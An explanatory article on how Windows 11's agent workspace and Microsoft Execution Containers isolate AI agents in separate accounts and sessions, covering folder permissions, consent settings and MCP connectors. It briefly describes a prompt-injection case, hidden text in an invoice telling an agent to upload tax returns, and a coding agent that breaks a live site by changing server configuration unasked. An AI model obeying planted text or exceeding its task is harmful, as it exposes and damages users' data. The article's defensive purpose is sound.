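# Isolated workspaces for AI agents built into personal computer operating systems

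## Why an agent on a personal computer needs its own account

An isolated workspace for an AI agent is an area of a personal computer's operating system where the agent has its own user account and desktop, separate from those of the person using the machine. An AI agent here means a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions on a computer to complete a task. Some agents call other programs directly, while others look at the screen and click, type and scroll as a person would. Microsoft announced the most developed such workspace, the Windows 11 agent workspace, in October 2025. In 2026 it followed with Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), a software kit that developers use to run agents, or the code that agents write, under declared limits. Normally, a program on a PC has all the powers of whoever started it, but both products depart from this.

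### What an agent can reach when it runs as the user

An account is an operating system's record of someone who may use the machine, and the system ties that person's files, settings and rights to it. When a user signs in to Windows, the system creates an access token, a data object that identifies the account and lists its groups and privileges. Every program the user then starts receives a copy. Each file and folder has an access control list, which names the accounts that may read or change it. When a program tries to open a file, Windows compares the token with the list in the same way whether the user double-clicked the file or a model picked it.

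Ordinary programs have always had more power than they need under this arrangement. A spreadsheet program could go through the user's photographs if its makers had written it to. Except in the case of malware, this excess mattered little, because the makers decided in advance what the program would do. The makers of an agent cannot decide in advance everything it will do. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) points out that a model often writes new code for each request, and that this code can read, act and chain operations.

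An agent running as the user can open any document the user can open, including tax returns, medical letters and any private keys used to log in to servers. It can start the user's browser, where the mailbox and the bank may already be signed in. It can also see the screen, because it shares the user's session, which is one signed-in instance of Windows with its own desktop, clipboard, input and running programs. Programs that share a desktop, the surface on which they draw their windows, can generally capture what the others display and send them clicks and keystrokes. An agent that works by clicking depends on this, but sharing a session also lets it read a chat left open in another window or paste a password the user copied a minute ago. The agent and the user also share one mouse pointer.

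A self-employed electrician might ask an agent to rename 40 invoices in the Downloads folder, move them to Documents and fill in a spreadsheet with the amounts. Downloads and Documents are two of the six "known folders" that an agent can receive access to in the agent workspace; the others are Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. If the six folders on the electrician's PC hold 12,000 files, the job involves 41 of them, about a third of one per cent. Yet an agent running under the electrician's account could read, overwrite or delete nearly all 12,000, and much else on the PC. Windows Central's *Microsoft is adding an 'experimental agentic features' toggle to Windows 11* gives a similar task, renaming a bunch of files, as one use of Microsoft's own agent.

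The electrician's agent can cause harm without an attack. The model may misread a date and overwrite one invoice with another, or it may do something sensible that nobody authorized. *Microsoft Execution Containers*, Microsoft's post on the general release of MXC, gives the example of a coding agent asked to update a website. The agent may conclude that changing the production server's configuration is the fastest way to finish, and break the live site. Similarly, the electrician's agent might reorganize a cluttered Documents folder without being asked.

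Another risk is prompt injection, in which an agent takes text planted in a document, web page or window as an instruction. For example, one of the 40 invoices could come from a stranger and contain an instruction, in white letters on a white page, to upload the tax returns to a web address. Microsoft calls this cross-prompt injection, or XPIA. *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), its support article for the agent workspace, lists stolen data and installed malware among the possible results.

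Telling the agent to touch only the 41 files can't reliably restrict it, because the model receives both that instruction and the planted line as text and has to work out which to follow. Microsoft's MXC post concludes that "an agent cannot be its own security authority." The limit has to come from something that the model's output cannot alter. A separate account is the most readily available option, since Windows has checked accounts against access control lists for decades. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025), which announced the agent workspace, compares giving an agent access to a folder to sharing one with a relative or coworker who has an account on the same PC.

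A separate account would keep the agent away from the browser's saved logins, the server keys and the open mailbox. It would not protect tax returns stored in Documents, because the agent needs that folder for its work.

A separate account also helps to establish who did what. If an invoice disappears, the log for a shared account shows that the electrician's account deleted it, but not whether the electrician or the agent did so. Attribution is harder when an agent stays in the user's own session. As of 25 November 2026, Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* described tagging such an agent's processes and tokens so that administrators can attribute them. It described the contribution of Entra, Microsoft's identity service for organizations, as still to come.

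All the accounts and sessions on a PC share one kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory and devices and enforces permission checks. A flaw in the kernel can undo the separation between accounts. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, separated from the host by a layer of software called a hypervisor. It offers a stronger barrier but takes more memory and processing power. For the agent workspace, Microsoft chose a separate session, which it considers more efficient for common operations than a full virtual machine such as Windows Sandbox.

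Process isolation is a lighter option that restricts one program and its child processes inside the user's own session. Microsoft considers it ideal for coding agents, which have to respond quickly, but suggests a separate session for work that involves many long-running processes or needs its own desktop. The case for a separate account is therefore strongest for an agent that clicks through apps for half an hour while the user does something else. Even then, the separate account lacks the electrician's saved logins, so the agent cannot email the finished spreadsheet to the accountant until somebody signs it in.

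### Microsoft's goals and principles

Microsoft's support article sets three goals for agents on Windows. Non-repudiation means that people can observe everything an agent does and tell it apart from what the user does. Confidentiality means that an agent handling protected data meets or exceeds the security and privacy standards for that data. Authorization means that users approve all requests for their data and all actions the agent takes.

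Taken literally, that last goal would require 120 approvals from the electrician for forty renames, forty moves and forty spreadsheet rows. Few people would read the later ones. The six design principles in the same article are more practical, since they let a user review the steps of a plan, approve the whole plan and then watch the agent carry it out. The agent must be able to stop and ask when it needs a decision.

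The other five principles cover containment, logging, privileges, ownership and privacy. Agents can be attacked like any other software, so it must be possible to contain their actions. They must log their activities, and Windows should be able to verify those activities with a tamper-evident audit log. An agent must never have more rights than the user who started it, and its rights should be "granular, specific and time bound". It may access sensitive information, such as credit card data, only in contexts the user has authorized. Nobody on the system, including administrators, should have special access to an agent except the owner it acts for. Windows should help agents keep to Microsoft's privacy commitments and process data only for clearly defined purposes.

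The original announcement listed four principles, which overlap with these six but include a requirement that the six omit. Agents that integrate with Windows must be signed by a trusted source, so that malicious or badly made ones can be revoked and blocked. Microsoft presented the four as conditions that agents must meet to use the new capabilities, but they are statements of intent, and the first preview did not meet all of them.

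### From the announcement to December 2026

Microsoft announced the agent workspace on 16 October 2025, along with the first agent to use it, Copilot Actions. Copilot Actions is part of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and works on local files and in desktop apps. Both the workspace and the agent were experimental, and Microsoft said Copilot Actions would be off until the user turned on a setting.

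That setting, "Experimental agentic features", arrived a month later in Windows 11 build 26220.7262, a test version for members of the Windows Insider programme, as Thurrott's *New Dev and Beta Build Enables New Agentic Features* reported. Microsoft's release post, *Announcing Windows 11 Insider Preview Build 26220.7262 (Dev & Beta Channels)* (2025), is dated 17 November 2025. Copilot Actions began to reach Insiders the same day, everywhere except the European Economic Area. Microsoft's *Copilot on Windows* (2025) suggested using the agent for jobs such as sorting holiday photos, organizing the Downloads folder and extracting information from a PDF. It also warned that the agent might make mistakes or struggle with complex interfaces, and asked users to monitor its work closely.

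Distinguishing the agent from the user was a goal of the workspace's design from the start. Microsoft described the workspace as a private preview at its Ignite conference on 18 November. Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025) introduced an "Agent ID", separate from the user's identity, for auditing what an agent does, and Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025) promised to attribute every action inside the workspace to such an identity.

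Authorization controls were slower to arrive. In the November version, turning on the setting allowed agents to obtain read and write access to all six known folders, and users could limit that access only by turning the setting off. The electrician had to either make all 12,000 files available to agents or go without one. In December 2025, preview builds from 26100.7344 onward added per-agent consent. Windows now asked for permission by default before an agent could use the folders, and the user could decide separately for each agent. On 5 December Microsoft also updated its support article to cover agent connectors running in the workspace. These are small servers through which an agent reaches an app or system tool.

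On 2 June 2026, at its Build conference, Microsoft introduced an early preview of MXC, which lets developers declare what an agent or its code may access and has Windows enforce those limits. MXC became generally available on Windows 11 on 7 October 2026 (eSecurity Planet, *Microsoft Execution Containers GA*, 2026; Chen, *Microsoft Copilot Gets File and App Control in Windows*, 2026).

Session isolation, one of the containers that MXC offers, looks much like the agent workspace. It runs the agent as a different user in a different session, away from the user's desktop, clipboard and input devices. It is reasonable to infer that the two use the same underlying Windows technology, but Microsoft did not mention the agent workspace when it described session isolation in June. The two were not interchangeable. A user turns on the workspace in Settings, whereas a developer builds session isolation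 into a product. The workspace gave an agent a desktop from the beginning, while the first release of session isolation supported only non-interactive sessions, which suit background programs better than an agent that works by clicking.

Meanwhile, Copilot was changing. Rubino (2026), in *The AI built for work*, described the new Copilot of September 2026 as a strategic reset, and the announcement reposted as *Microsoft Introducing new Unified Copilot Desktop App with Home, Code, and Autopilot* presented it as a single desktop app. In October, according to Chen, Copilot gained access to files and the ability to act across the system on Copilot+ PCs, Microsoft's class of computers with hardware for running AI models. A tutorial from the same month, *Enable or Disable Copilot Cowork to Automatically Take Actions in Copilot app*, covers Copilot Cowork, which can act on the user's behalf in the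 Windows 11 app. Cowork seems similar in purpose to Copilot Actions, but that does not establish that it replaced Copilot Actions or runs in an agent workspace.

As of December 2026, MXC is a released product, but the status of the agent workspace and Copilot Actions is unclear. In June 2026 Microsoft still described both the experimental setting and Copilot Actions as being in preview. By late November its main page for developers of Windows agents listed MXC's process isolation and session containers but did not mention the agent workspace or Copilot Actions. The most likely explanation seems to be that Microsoft moved its effort to MXC and left the older preview as it was, but it may instead have renamed the workspace or folded it into MXC. Absence from a developer page is weak evidence of withdrawal, so the agent workspace is best described as a preview feature whose future is uncertain.

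## Turning on the Windows workspace: what is created and what is separated

One setting in Windows 11 controls whether a PC can have agent workspaces. The PC needs an Insider build that includes the setting. Copilot Actions also requires version 1.25112.74 or later of the Copilot app, according to Windows Report's *Copilot Actions Starts Rolling Out to Windows Insiders*.

### Turning on the setting

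Brink, in *Enable or Disable Experimental Agentic Features in Windows 11*, gives the following steps:

1. Sign in with an administrator account and open Settings.
2. Choose System, then AI components.
3. Under "Agent settings", turn on "Experimental agentic features".
4. Choose "Turn on" in the dialog that appears.

Microsoft's October 2025 announcement listed the setting one level deeper, on a page called "Agent tools", so early instructions may not match the screen.

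Turning on the setting allows Windows to create agent accounts and workspaces, but does not start an agent. Microsoft describes the setting as a security feature with no AI capabilities of its own. Windows Latest turned it on in the first build that had it and found that the workspace did not work yet.

The workspace is off by default, and Microsoft says Windows creates agent accounts only after someone turns it on, so installing an update does not add one to a family PC. In a hostile blog post, *Copilot Actions Expands Every Threat Vector Microsoft Already Fucked Up*, Sam Bent doubts that the default will protect people for long. Bent expects that a company's IT department might turn the setting on for every PC, or that Microsoft might change the default later. Both are possible, but neither is a fault in the current setting.

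Only an administrator can turn the setting on or off. The person who sets up a home PC normally has an administrator account, so the electrician from the earlier example can probably change the setting without help. A teenager with a standard account on the same PC cannot change it, even to turn it off after a parent has turned it on.

The setting applies to everyone who uses the device. If the electrician turns it on to deal with some invoices, a partner and a teenager who share the PC can also run agents from their own accounts. This should not give the electrician's agent access to the partner's files, because an agent requests the known folders in the profile of the user it is working for. But the electrician has accepted the risks of an experimental feature for the whole household.

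Employees in an office usually have standard accounts, so the IT staff decide whether to turn the workspace on, and they can also control agents through policies. If six receptionists sign in to the same PC, that decision applies to all six, so an office that wants to try the feature with one volunteer should give that volunteer a separate PC.

The setting applies to every user because Windows stores it in the machine-wide part of the registry, its database of settings, rather than in the separate part for each user. Brink shows that turning on the setting changes a value named "Enabled" from 0 to 1 there, under IsoEnvBroker, a service (a background program that Windows can run no matter who is signed in). Standard accounts cannot normally change the machine-wide part of the registry. Adding an account to a PC is also an administrator's job, so it makes sense that allowing the creation of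 agent accounts requires an administrator.

### From request to clean-up

Suppose the electrician has turned on the setting and asks Copilot to deal with the 40 invoices. Microsoft has only outlined what happens next, but we can infer much of the rest from how Windows generally handles accounts and sessions.

Windows first gives the agent a standard account, which cannot change machine-wide settings or manage other people's accounts. Microsoft has not specified whether Windows creates this account when the administrator turns on the setting or only when the agent gets its first task.

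Origin's *ODR* (2026) offers some independent evidence about these accounts. It reverse-engineered the Windows software that runs agent connectors and found that a connector ran under a new, ordinary user account, while the program that had called it stayed under the user's own. In 2025 Microsoft had promised stricter rules for agent accounts in later releases. Origin's finding suggests that by March 2026 Microsoft had not implemented those rules through a new type of account, though it could also do so by tightening an ordinary account's permissions.

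Windows then signs the agent in as it would a person, by creating an access token for the account, loading the account's personal settings and opening a session with its own ID number. The electrician stays signed in to the first session and can keep writing a quote for a customer. The agent also has a desktop, which does not take over the monitor.

Next, the apps for the job start on the agent's desktop. They run under the agent account instead of the electrician's, as Microsoft confirms for everything that Copilot Actions drives. The spreadsheet program therefore reads its preferences from the agent's profile, which has none, at least the first time. It will probably open as it would for a new user, perhaps with a welcome screen or a request to sign in to a subscription. The electrician's templates and list of recent files will be missing.

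The agent can work on the invoices once its account has access to the electrician's Downloads and Documents folders. It works directly on the files there, so changes appear while the job is still running.

At the end, Windows closes the agent's session and any programs still running in it. Microsoft's notes on known faults imply that this should happen when the user closes the Copilot Actions conversation or the app exits, so the session may stay open after the agent finishes the fortieth invoice. The renamed invoices and the completed spreadsheet stay in Documents, as the electrician wants, but any invoice the agent overwrote by mistake also stays overwritten. Windows Latest points out that Windows Sandbox, by comparison, deletes everything inside it when it closes.

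Microsoft has documented the life of a session more fully for MXC, its developer kit, dividing it into five steps: provision, start, exec, stop and deprovision. Judging by the names, a program sets up the environment, opens the session, runs commands in it, closes it and removes what it set up. Since stopping and removing are separate steps, an environment could be kept after one session ends and reused for another.

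All of MXC's containers can set up, run one command and tear everything down, but according to Origin, only session isolation also offers the five separate steps. With those steps, an agent renaming 40 invoices could set up once instead of 40 times, if each invoice took one command. Microsoft has not said whether the agent workspace also keeps an account from one job to the next.

### The report of a Remote Desktop child session

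Bent states that the agent workspace is a Remote Desktop child session. Remote Desktop is the Windows technology for using one computer's desktop from another, but in a child session the connection loops back to the same computer. Microsoft's *Child Sessions* describes a child session as tied to the user's existing session, called the parent session. The child session ends when the agent or user signs out of it, or when the parent session ends. Windows has supported child sessions since Windows 8.

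The claim is plausible because Microsoft needed a way to keep two desktops active at once, and child sessions already provided one. Desktop editions of Windows normally let only one person work at a time, and when a second person signs in, the first person's session goes into the background.

However, Bent gives no source for the claim, and Microsoft calls the workspace only "a separate Windows session". A PC can also have only one active and connected child session at a time, whereas Microsoft gives each agent its own workspace. These would conflict if several agents could work at once, and Microsoft has not made clear whether they can. The child-session report is therefore unconfirmed, but it matters for security because Bent argues that any flaw in Remote Desktop could become a way into the workspace.

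### What is separate and what is shared

The agent workspace gives an agent its own account and its own session. The account determines which files, settings and secrets the agent can open, and the session determines which windows it can see and which clipboard, mouse and keyboard input it can use. Windows can separate one without the other. For example, its "Run as different user" command starts a program under another account but leaves it on the same desktop, where it may still be able to take screenshots. Two sessions under one account would have separate screens but the same files.

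| Part of the PC | Separate or shared? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| User profile | Separate, apart from folders the user grants | Access control lists keep other standard accounts out |
| Personal registry settings | Separate | Windows loads a different settings file for each account |
| Protected secrets, such as saved passwords | Separate | The encryption keys belong to one account |
| Clipboard | Separate | Each session has its own |
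| Screen | Separate | Programs draw on and capture desktops in their own session |
| Mouse and keyboard input | Separate | Clicks and keystrokes stay within one session |
| Folders open to every account | Shared | Their access control lists admit the agent account too |
| Machine-wide apps | Shared | Every account may run them |
| Kernel | Shared | One kernel serves all sessions |
| Hardware | Shared | All sessions draw on the same processor, memory and disk |
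| Network connection | Shared | All sessions use the same network adapters |

Microsoft's *MCP containment* confirms much of this for agent connectors, which use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and run in an agent session under an agent account. A contained connector has no direct access to the user's settings, registry, credentials, apps or windows, and it can open the user's files only with permission. It can use the internet, run programs in its own session, and read and write the agent's own files and registry.

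**Files, settings and secrets.** A user profile is the folder under C:\Users that holds a person's documents and much of their app data. Its access control list normally grants access to the owner, administrators and Windows itself. The agent account is none of these, so the list has no entry that allows it to open the electrician's browser data, and Windows blocks the attempt.

The profile also contains a file with the user's personal part of the registry. Windows loads this file at sign-in and presents it to programs as the settings of the "current user", so a program in the agent's session reads the agent's settings. If the agent changes the display language of the spreadsheet program, the language normally stays the same for the electrician.

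Windows also protects some secrets by encryption. Apps can use Windows to encrypt data with keys tied to the user's account, and browsers do this to help protect saved passwords. If a copy of the browser's password file ended up in Documents, the agent could open it but would lack the electrician's key to decrypt it. A plain text list of passwords does not have this protection. Bent points out that people keep such lists in their personal folders, along with exported browser passwords and private keys.

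**The clipboard, screen and input** depend on an object called a window station, which contains a clipboard and one or more desktops. Microsoft's *Remote Desktop Sessions* explains that each session has its own interactive window station, always named WinSta0. A program that uses that name gets the window station in its own session. Each WinSta0 has three standard desktops, for signing in, the screen saver and the user's apps.

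If the electrician copies a password, it goes to a clipboard that the agent's programs cannot read. When the agent takes a screenshot, it captures its own desktop, not the chat window on the electrician's. The agent also has its own pointer, and the electrician cannot accidentally type into the agent's spreadsheet. Microsoft says this separation, in the sessions that MXC uses, makes three attacks harder: fake windows that deceive the user, simulated input sent to the user's programs, and leaks of data from one session to another.

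**Folders and apps open to everyone.** Microsoft warns that an agent account can open any folder that all signed-in accounts can open, such as public user profiles. A folder created directly on the C: drive, outside C:\Users, normally inherits permissions that let every signed-in account read and change its contents. If the electrician keeps tax returns in C:\Tax, the agent may be able to read them even if the electrician has granted it no folders. Moving the returns into the electrician's user profile, but outside the six known folders, would prevent this.

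Access to apps works in much the same way. A program installed for all users usually sits in C:\Program Files, where a standard account can run it but not alter it, but one installed only for the electrician often sits in the electrician's profile, which the agent can't reach.

Both sessions rely on the same kernel to check permissions, so the separation is only as reliable as that kernel. They also share the same hardware. If the agent fills the disk with temporary files, the electrician can't save the quote, even though the agent never touched the electrician's folders.

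Both sessions connect to the internet through the same adapters, so they appear to the router as one computer. The agent can generally reach other devices on the home or office network, such as a storage drive with no password. It can also usually connect to a program on the same PC that accepts local network connections, such as a test database, because Windows does not separate these connections by session.

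### Costs and known faults

Microsoft says the workspace's use of memory and processor time depends on how active the agent is. Windows Latest noticed that the setting carries a warning about performance and complained that Microsoft gave no figures. There seem to be no independent measurements of how much a workspace slows down a typical PC.

A second session uses extra memory because it needs its own background programs for signing in and drawing windows, and its own copy of every app the agent uses. If the electrician and the agent both have spreadsheets open, two copies of the spreadsheet program are running. Windows can share much of the program's code between the two copies, but each needs separate memory for its data. An agent in a workspace should therefore use more memory than one that shares the user's session, but less than one in a virtual machine.

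Microsoft lists three faults in builds from 26220.7262 onward. It last updated the list in December 2025 and may have fixed some of them since.

First, the PC will not sleep while Copilot has active conversations. Sleep suspends the programs in every session, so the agent could not keep working while the electrician's session slept. Windows lets programs such as video players keep a PC awake while they work, and something similar may be happening here, though Microsoft has not explained the cause. An electrician who forgets to close a conversation on an unplugged laptop could return to a flat battery.

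The second fault appears when the user tries to shut down or restart. Windows may warn that "Someone else is still using this PC" and could lose unsaved work. It normally shows this message when another family member is still signed in, but the agent's signed-in account triggers it too. The warning is partly correct, since shutting down ends every session and could destroy a half-finished spreadsheet in the agent's. On a shared PC, however, the electrician can no longer tell whether "someone else" is the agent or a partner with an unsaved letter. After seeing the message every evening because of the agent, the electrician may begin to ignore it.

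Microsoft suggests fixing both problems by closing any Copilot Actions conversations, or by right-clicking the Copilot icon in the system tray and choosing "Quit". If the shutdown warning still appears, another person is probably signed in.

The third fault affects organizations that use Endpoint Privilege Management, a Microsoft tool that lets employees with standard accounts run approved programs with administrator rights. Each account that signs in to Windows needs a profile, and on these PCs the agent accounts can also get profiles managed by Intune, Microsoft's service for managing company devices. Windows should remove these when the conversation closes or the app exits, but some remain in C:\Users, usually with names that end in a dollar sign. Microsoft said it was working on a fix but gave no way to prevent the problem until then. An administrator who finds an unfamiliar profile of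 this kind should check whether an agent left it before treating it as a sign of an intruder.

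## Choosing which files, apps and connectors the agent can use

A new agent account cannot open the electrician's Downloads or Documents folder, so the agent cannot start on the invoices until Windows changes the permissions on those folders. The user controls this access mainly through a consent dialog, which covers the six known folders. Other folders, apps and agent connectors follow different rules, and an agent can use some of them before the user approves anything.

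### Reading a folder's access control list

Microsoft says the user can see when an agent has been given access to a folder in the folder's access control settings. In other words, Windows adds the agent account to the folder's access control list. To check, the electrician can right-click Documents, choose Properties and open the Security tab, which lists the accounts and groups with access. Selecting one shows its rights.

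The Windows command `icacls` prints the same list in a compact form. After a grant, the result for Documents might look like this, although a real agent account will probably have a less readable name than "CopilotAgent":

```
C:\Users\Electrician\Documents  PC\CopilotAgent:(OI)(CI)(M)
                                NT AUTHORITY\SYSTEM:(I)(OI)(CI)(F)
                                BUILTIN\Administrators:(I)(OI)(CI)(F)
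                                PC\Electrician:(I)(OI)(CI)(F)
```

Each line names an account or group and then gives codes for its rights.

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| (F) | Full control: read, change and delete files, and edit the access control list |
| (M) | Modify: read, change and delete files |
| (RX) | Read files and run programs |
| (R) | Read only |
| (OI) | Files in the folder receive the same entry |
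| (CI) | Subfolders receive the same entry |
| (I) | The entry came from the parent folder |

The CopilotAgent line lets the agent read, change and delete everything in Documents, including subfolders. It has no (I) because Windows added it to Documents directly, whereas the other three entries are inherited from the electrician's profile folder. Microsoft describes the grant only as "read and write access", but Windows most likely grants Modify, since a program generally needs delete permission to rename or move a file.

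If Windows deletes an agent account but leaves its entry behind, the list shows a long identifier beginning with S-1-5-21 instead of a name. The electrician can also use the list to confirm that an entry is gone after revoking access. Because Windows checks the list when a program opens a file, revoking access does not close a file the agent already has open. It also does not recover copies the agent has made elsewhere.

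### Consent for each agent

Windows Latest's *Windows 11 AI Agent feature* (2025) reported that agents in the November 2025 design had access to the known folders by default. One administrator's decision to turn on the setting therefore covered every agent and every user. For example, if a parent turned it on, an agent that a teenager started on the same PC could access the teenager's six known folders without asking the teenager.

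This was hard to reconcile with the principles Microsoft had published a month earlier, under which an agent would get only the resources the user had explicitly granted. At its Ignite conference on 18 November, Microsoft promised that Windows would always ask the first time an agent wanted access to files. It documented the consent dialog on 5 December, after the news site Windows Latest had asked it for a statement, according to the site's *Windows 11 AI ask consent to access personal files* (2025).

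The dialog requires build 26100.7344 or later on Windows 11 version 24H2, or 26200.7344 or later on version 25H2. The digits after the dot are the ones to compare, because build 26220.7262, the first Insider build with the setting, has a higher number before the dot but still uses the November design. The command `winver` shows a PC's build.

To change a decision later, the electrician can open Settings, choose System, AI components and then Agents, select the agent and go to "Files". There are three options:

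- **Allow always** lets the agent use the six folders whenever it needs them.
- **Ask every time** makes Windows ask the user whenever the agent needs the folders.
- **Never allow** makes Windows refuse the agent's requests.

The dialog that Windows Latest saw offered "Not now" instead of "Never allow", so anyone who wants to refuse an agent permanently should do it in Settings.

For the invoices, "Ask every time" is the sensible choice. If the electrician later has the same agent look up a tile supplier's opening hours and a Windows prompt requests access to personal files, something has probably gone wrong. Microsoft's article does not specify whether one approval covers a whole conversation or a single operation. If Windows showed a prompt for each of the 40 invoices, the electrician would soon be tempted to switch to "Allow always".

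If the PC has three agents, per-agent consent now lets the electrician give one access to the files and refuse the other two. But the approved agent can still open all 12,000 files in the six folders, as it could have in November.

### Single folders, read-only access and time limits

The electrician cannot use the dialog to share Downloads and Documents while keeping Pictures private. TechRadar's *Microsoft explains how Windows 11's AI agents will get access* noted this restriction when the dialog was new and suggested that Microsoft might relax it, but there is little sign that it has.

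The best technical evidence comes from Origin, which in March 2026 examined the database where Windows records consent for connectors. The database had separate tables for resource types and operations, which would suit finer permissions, but the only resource listed was "Files" and the only operation was "KnownFolders". In September 2026, *Windows 11 AI Consent Now Required for Agent File Access* (Mills, 2026) still described the six folders as a single unit, but it mostly retells the December change, so it is weaker evidence that nothing had changed by then.

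The three options also cover reading and writing together, so an agent given access to invoices only to add up the amounts can also delete them. Access has no expiry date, although Microsoft's principles call for it to be "time bound". The nearest equivalent is "Ask every time".

MXC offers finer control, but the developer or IT department usually sets it. In the website example from *Microsoft Execution Containers*, the coding agent can change the site's files but can only read the server's configuration. Microsoft announced in June 2026 that organizations can also use Intune to require MXC with their own file rules. Some apps let the user choose. In a demonstration on Microsoft's developer page, the software company Replit builds a file-cleanup app that works on a folder the user selects.

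Businesses may get more options. In October 2026, EconoTimes' *Microsoft Details Controls to Restrict AI Agents During Tasks* reported on controls that would let a company step in partway through a task and stop an agent from changing data, while still allowing it to read. These controls don't add a read-only option to the electrician's consent dialog.

### How much of the grant a job uses

One way to measure excess access is to divide the number of files a job needs by the number the agent can open. This job needs 40 invoices and the spreadsheet, which are 0.34% of the 12,000 files in the known folders, so the agent can open almost 300 unneeded files for each one it needs.

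The electrician can improve this figure by refusing the agent access to the known folders and sharing one dedicated folder with its account instead, as with a coworker's account. They would create this folder in the user profile, outside the six known folders, and use its Security tab to give the agent account the Modify right. If the folder contained only the invoices and the spreadsheet, the job would need 100% of the files in it.

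The agent will probably need the folder's full path, because it cannot browse the rest of the profile to find it. The electrician also has to know the agent account's name, and the old entry will not apply if Windows creates a new account for the next job. Developers can share folders from a program instead, but most users cannot.

A shared folder also accumulates files. If the electrician adds 40 invoices a month and never removes any, after a year the folder will contain 480 invoices and the spreadsheet. The latest job would need 41 of those 481 files, or 8.5%.

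A staging copy avoids this. The electrician copies the 40 invoices and the spreadsheet into the shared folder, lets the agent work on them, checks the result, moves it back and empties the folder. Copying the files in is safer than moving them, partly because a moved file can keep the permissions of its old folder. Copying also keeps the originals out of the agent's reach, so if the agent overwrites one invoice with another, the electrician still has both.

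| Arrangement | Files the agent can open | Share the job needs | Cost in convenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six known folders | 12,000 | 0.34% | One approval |
| Six known folders, after moving 200 private files elsewhere | 11,800 | 0.35% | Private files are no longer in their usual place |
| Shared folder with a year of invoices | 481 | 8.5% | Setting up the folder and saving invoices there |
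| Staging copy, emptied after each job | 41 | 100% | Copying, checking and moving files for every job |

The percentage measures excess access but doesn't reflect potential harm. Moving 200 tax and medical files out of Documents barely changes it, from 0.34% to 0.35%, but could prevent the most damaging leak. For an occasional job, making a staging copy is worth the few minutes it takes. Someone who uses an agent every day may find that too tedious, and would do better to move the most sensitive files out of Documents permanently.

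Any amount the electrician enters in the original spreadsheet while the agent is editing the staging copy will be missing from the finished version, and the electrician will have to combine the two by hand.

### Files and apps the dialog does not cover

An agent set to "Never allow" can still open files that are available to every account. According to Windows Latest, the Security tab for these files lists "Users" or "Authenticated Users". An agent account has whatever rights those groups have. If the tab lists only the electrician, SYSTEM and Administrators, the agent must be given access separately.

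For the C:\Tax folder from the earlier example, `icacls` might show this entry:

```
NT AUTHORITY\Authenticated Users:(I)(OI)(CI)(M)
```

The list does not name the agent, but the (M) lets it read, change and delete the tax returns. The (I) means the entry was inherited from the C: drive.

The Public folder, C:\Users\Public, is open to other accounts by design, so it could serve as a staging folder without any changes to permissions. But the electrician's partner, the teenager and any other agents on the PC could normally open the invoices too.

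Many USB sticks and memory cards use the exFAT file system, which has no access control lists, so Windows cannot keep one account out of a particular folder on them. If the electrician backs up Documents to such a stick and leaves it plugged in, the agent may be able to read the backup even though the electrician has refused it access to the originals.

Windows has a dialog for controlling an agent's access to folders, but not to apps. An agent can use every app installed for all users, so Microsoft suggests installing apps only for specific users or specifically for agents. The electrician could reinstall a photo editor for only one account, if its installer offers that choice. This is less practical for tools that come with Windows, such as the command prompt, which standard accounts can normally run.

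An agent that can use an app cannot always open the user's data in it. A mail program, for example, will open without the user's mailbox because the agent has not signed in. But an accounting program may keep its records in a folder that all users can open, so that several employees can share one PC. The agent could then open the business's records even if the user has not given it access to the known folders.

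### Redirected and synced folders

Windows lets people move known folders out of C:\Users, and Microsoft notes that the six folders may be "elsewhere on the filesystem". If the electrician has moved Pictures to a second drive, approving the known folders gives the agent access to the photos there. The Location tab in a folder's Properties shows where it is.

In an office, an employee's Documents folder may be on a file server. The agent may be unable to open it even after the employee approves access, because the server has its own permissions and may not recognize an agent account that exists only on the PC.

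Cloud storage creates a different problem because it can copy the agent's changes to other devices. 3dtested lists all six known folders as able to sync with a service such as OneDrive, Microsoft's cloud storage, although OneDrive's standard folder backup normally leaves out Downloads. The OneDrive program runs in the electrician's session, signed in to their account, and can sync a file without identifying which account changed it. If the agent deletes an invoice from a synced Documents folder, OneDrive can delete the online copy and then the copy on the electrician's laptop.

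The agent can cause this without the electrician's OneDrive password. A wrong edit can spread the same way, so a synced folder is a poor substitute for a backup.

Recovering the file may also be confusing. Windows keeps a separate Recycle Bin for each account, so an invoice the agent deleted may not appear in the electrician's, and some programs delete files without using the Recycle Bin. OneDrive's website is also worth checking, because it has its own recycle bin and keeps earlier versions of files for a time. It is safer to pause syncing before the job and check the folders before resuming, or to keep the staging folder out of OneDrive.

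### How agent connectors work

An agent can sometimes use an app through an agent connector instead of clicking through it. The connector gives the agent a set of named tools, such as one for searching files and another for moving them. Connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. Agents can find connectors in the On-Device Registry, a list kept by Windows.

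Microsoft's documentation describes several ways for developers to register a connector. The simplest for users is to include it in an app that uses MSIX, a Windows package format that gives the app a verifiable identity. Windows registers the connector when the user installs the app and removes it when they uninstall the app. Developers can also distribute a connector as a separate bundle, or register one by hand with the command-line tool `odr.exe`, which is useful for connectors that run on a remote server.

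How a connector is packaged affects security. A connector in an MSIX package runs in the agent session and must be an .exe program that declares its tools in advance. A bundle installed directly cannot run there, and agents can reach it through the registry only if the user turns on "Reduce protections for agent connectors". Microsoft provides that setting for testing and warns that it gives connectors more access. The electrician should leave it off, even if an app's instructions include turning it on.

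When the electrician asks Copilot to find the invoices through a connector, Windows puts an intermediary called the MCP proxy between the two. From the descriptions by Microsoft and Origin, the process is roughly as follows:

1. Copilot calls the proxy, which identifies Copilot from details such as its package and signing certificate.
2. Windows checks whether policy and the electrician's earlier decisions allow Copilot to use this connector.
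3. If there is no lasting decision, Windows asks the electrician and records the answer.
4. The connector starts in the agent session. If it needs the known folders, Windows asks for file access separately.
5. The proxy passes requests and results between Copilot and the connector.

Origin found that the consent database recorded the user, the agent's app and the connector for each decision, so the electrician's approval should not count as the partner's. Only SYSTEM, the account Windows itself uses, could open the database files, so an agent running under a standard account could not directly edit its own permissions. After the electrician chose to always allow a connector, Windows skipped further consent checks.

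File access is less precise. Windows grants it to the host app, the one the user deals with directly, and every connector that app uses shares it. Suppose the electrician approves file access so that Copilot can search for invoices. If Copilot also uses a parts supplier's connector to check prices, Microsoft's documentation implies that this connector can open the 12,000 files too. The connector can also use the internet. Before approving file access, the electrician should therefore go to the agent's page in Settings and turn off any connectors the job does not need.

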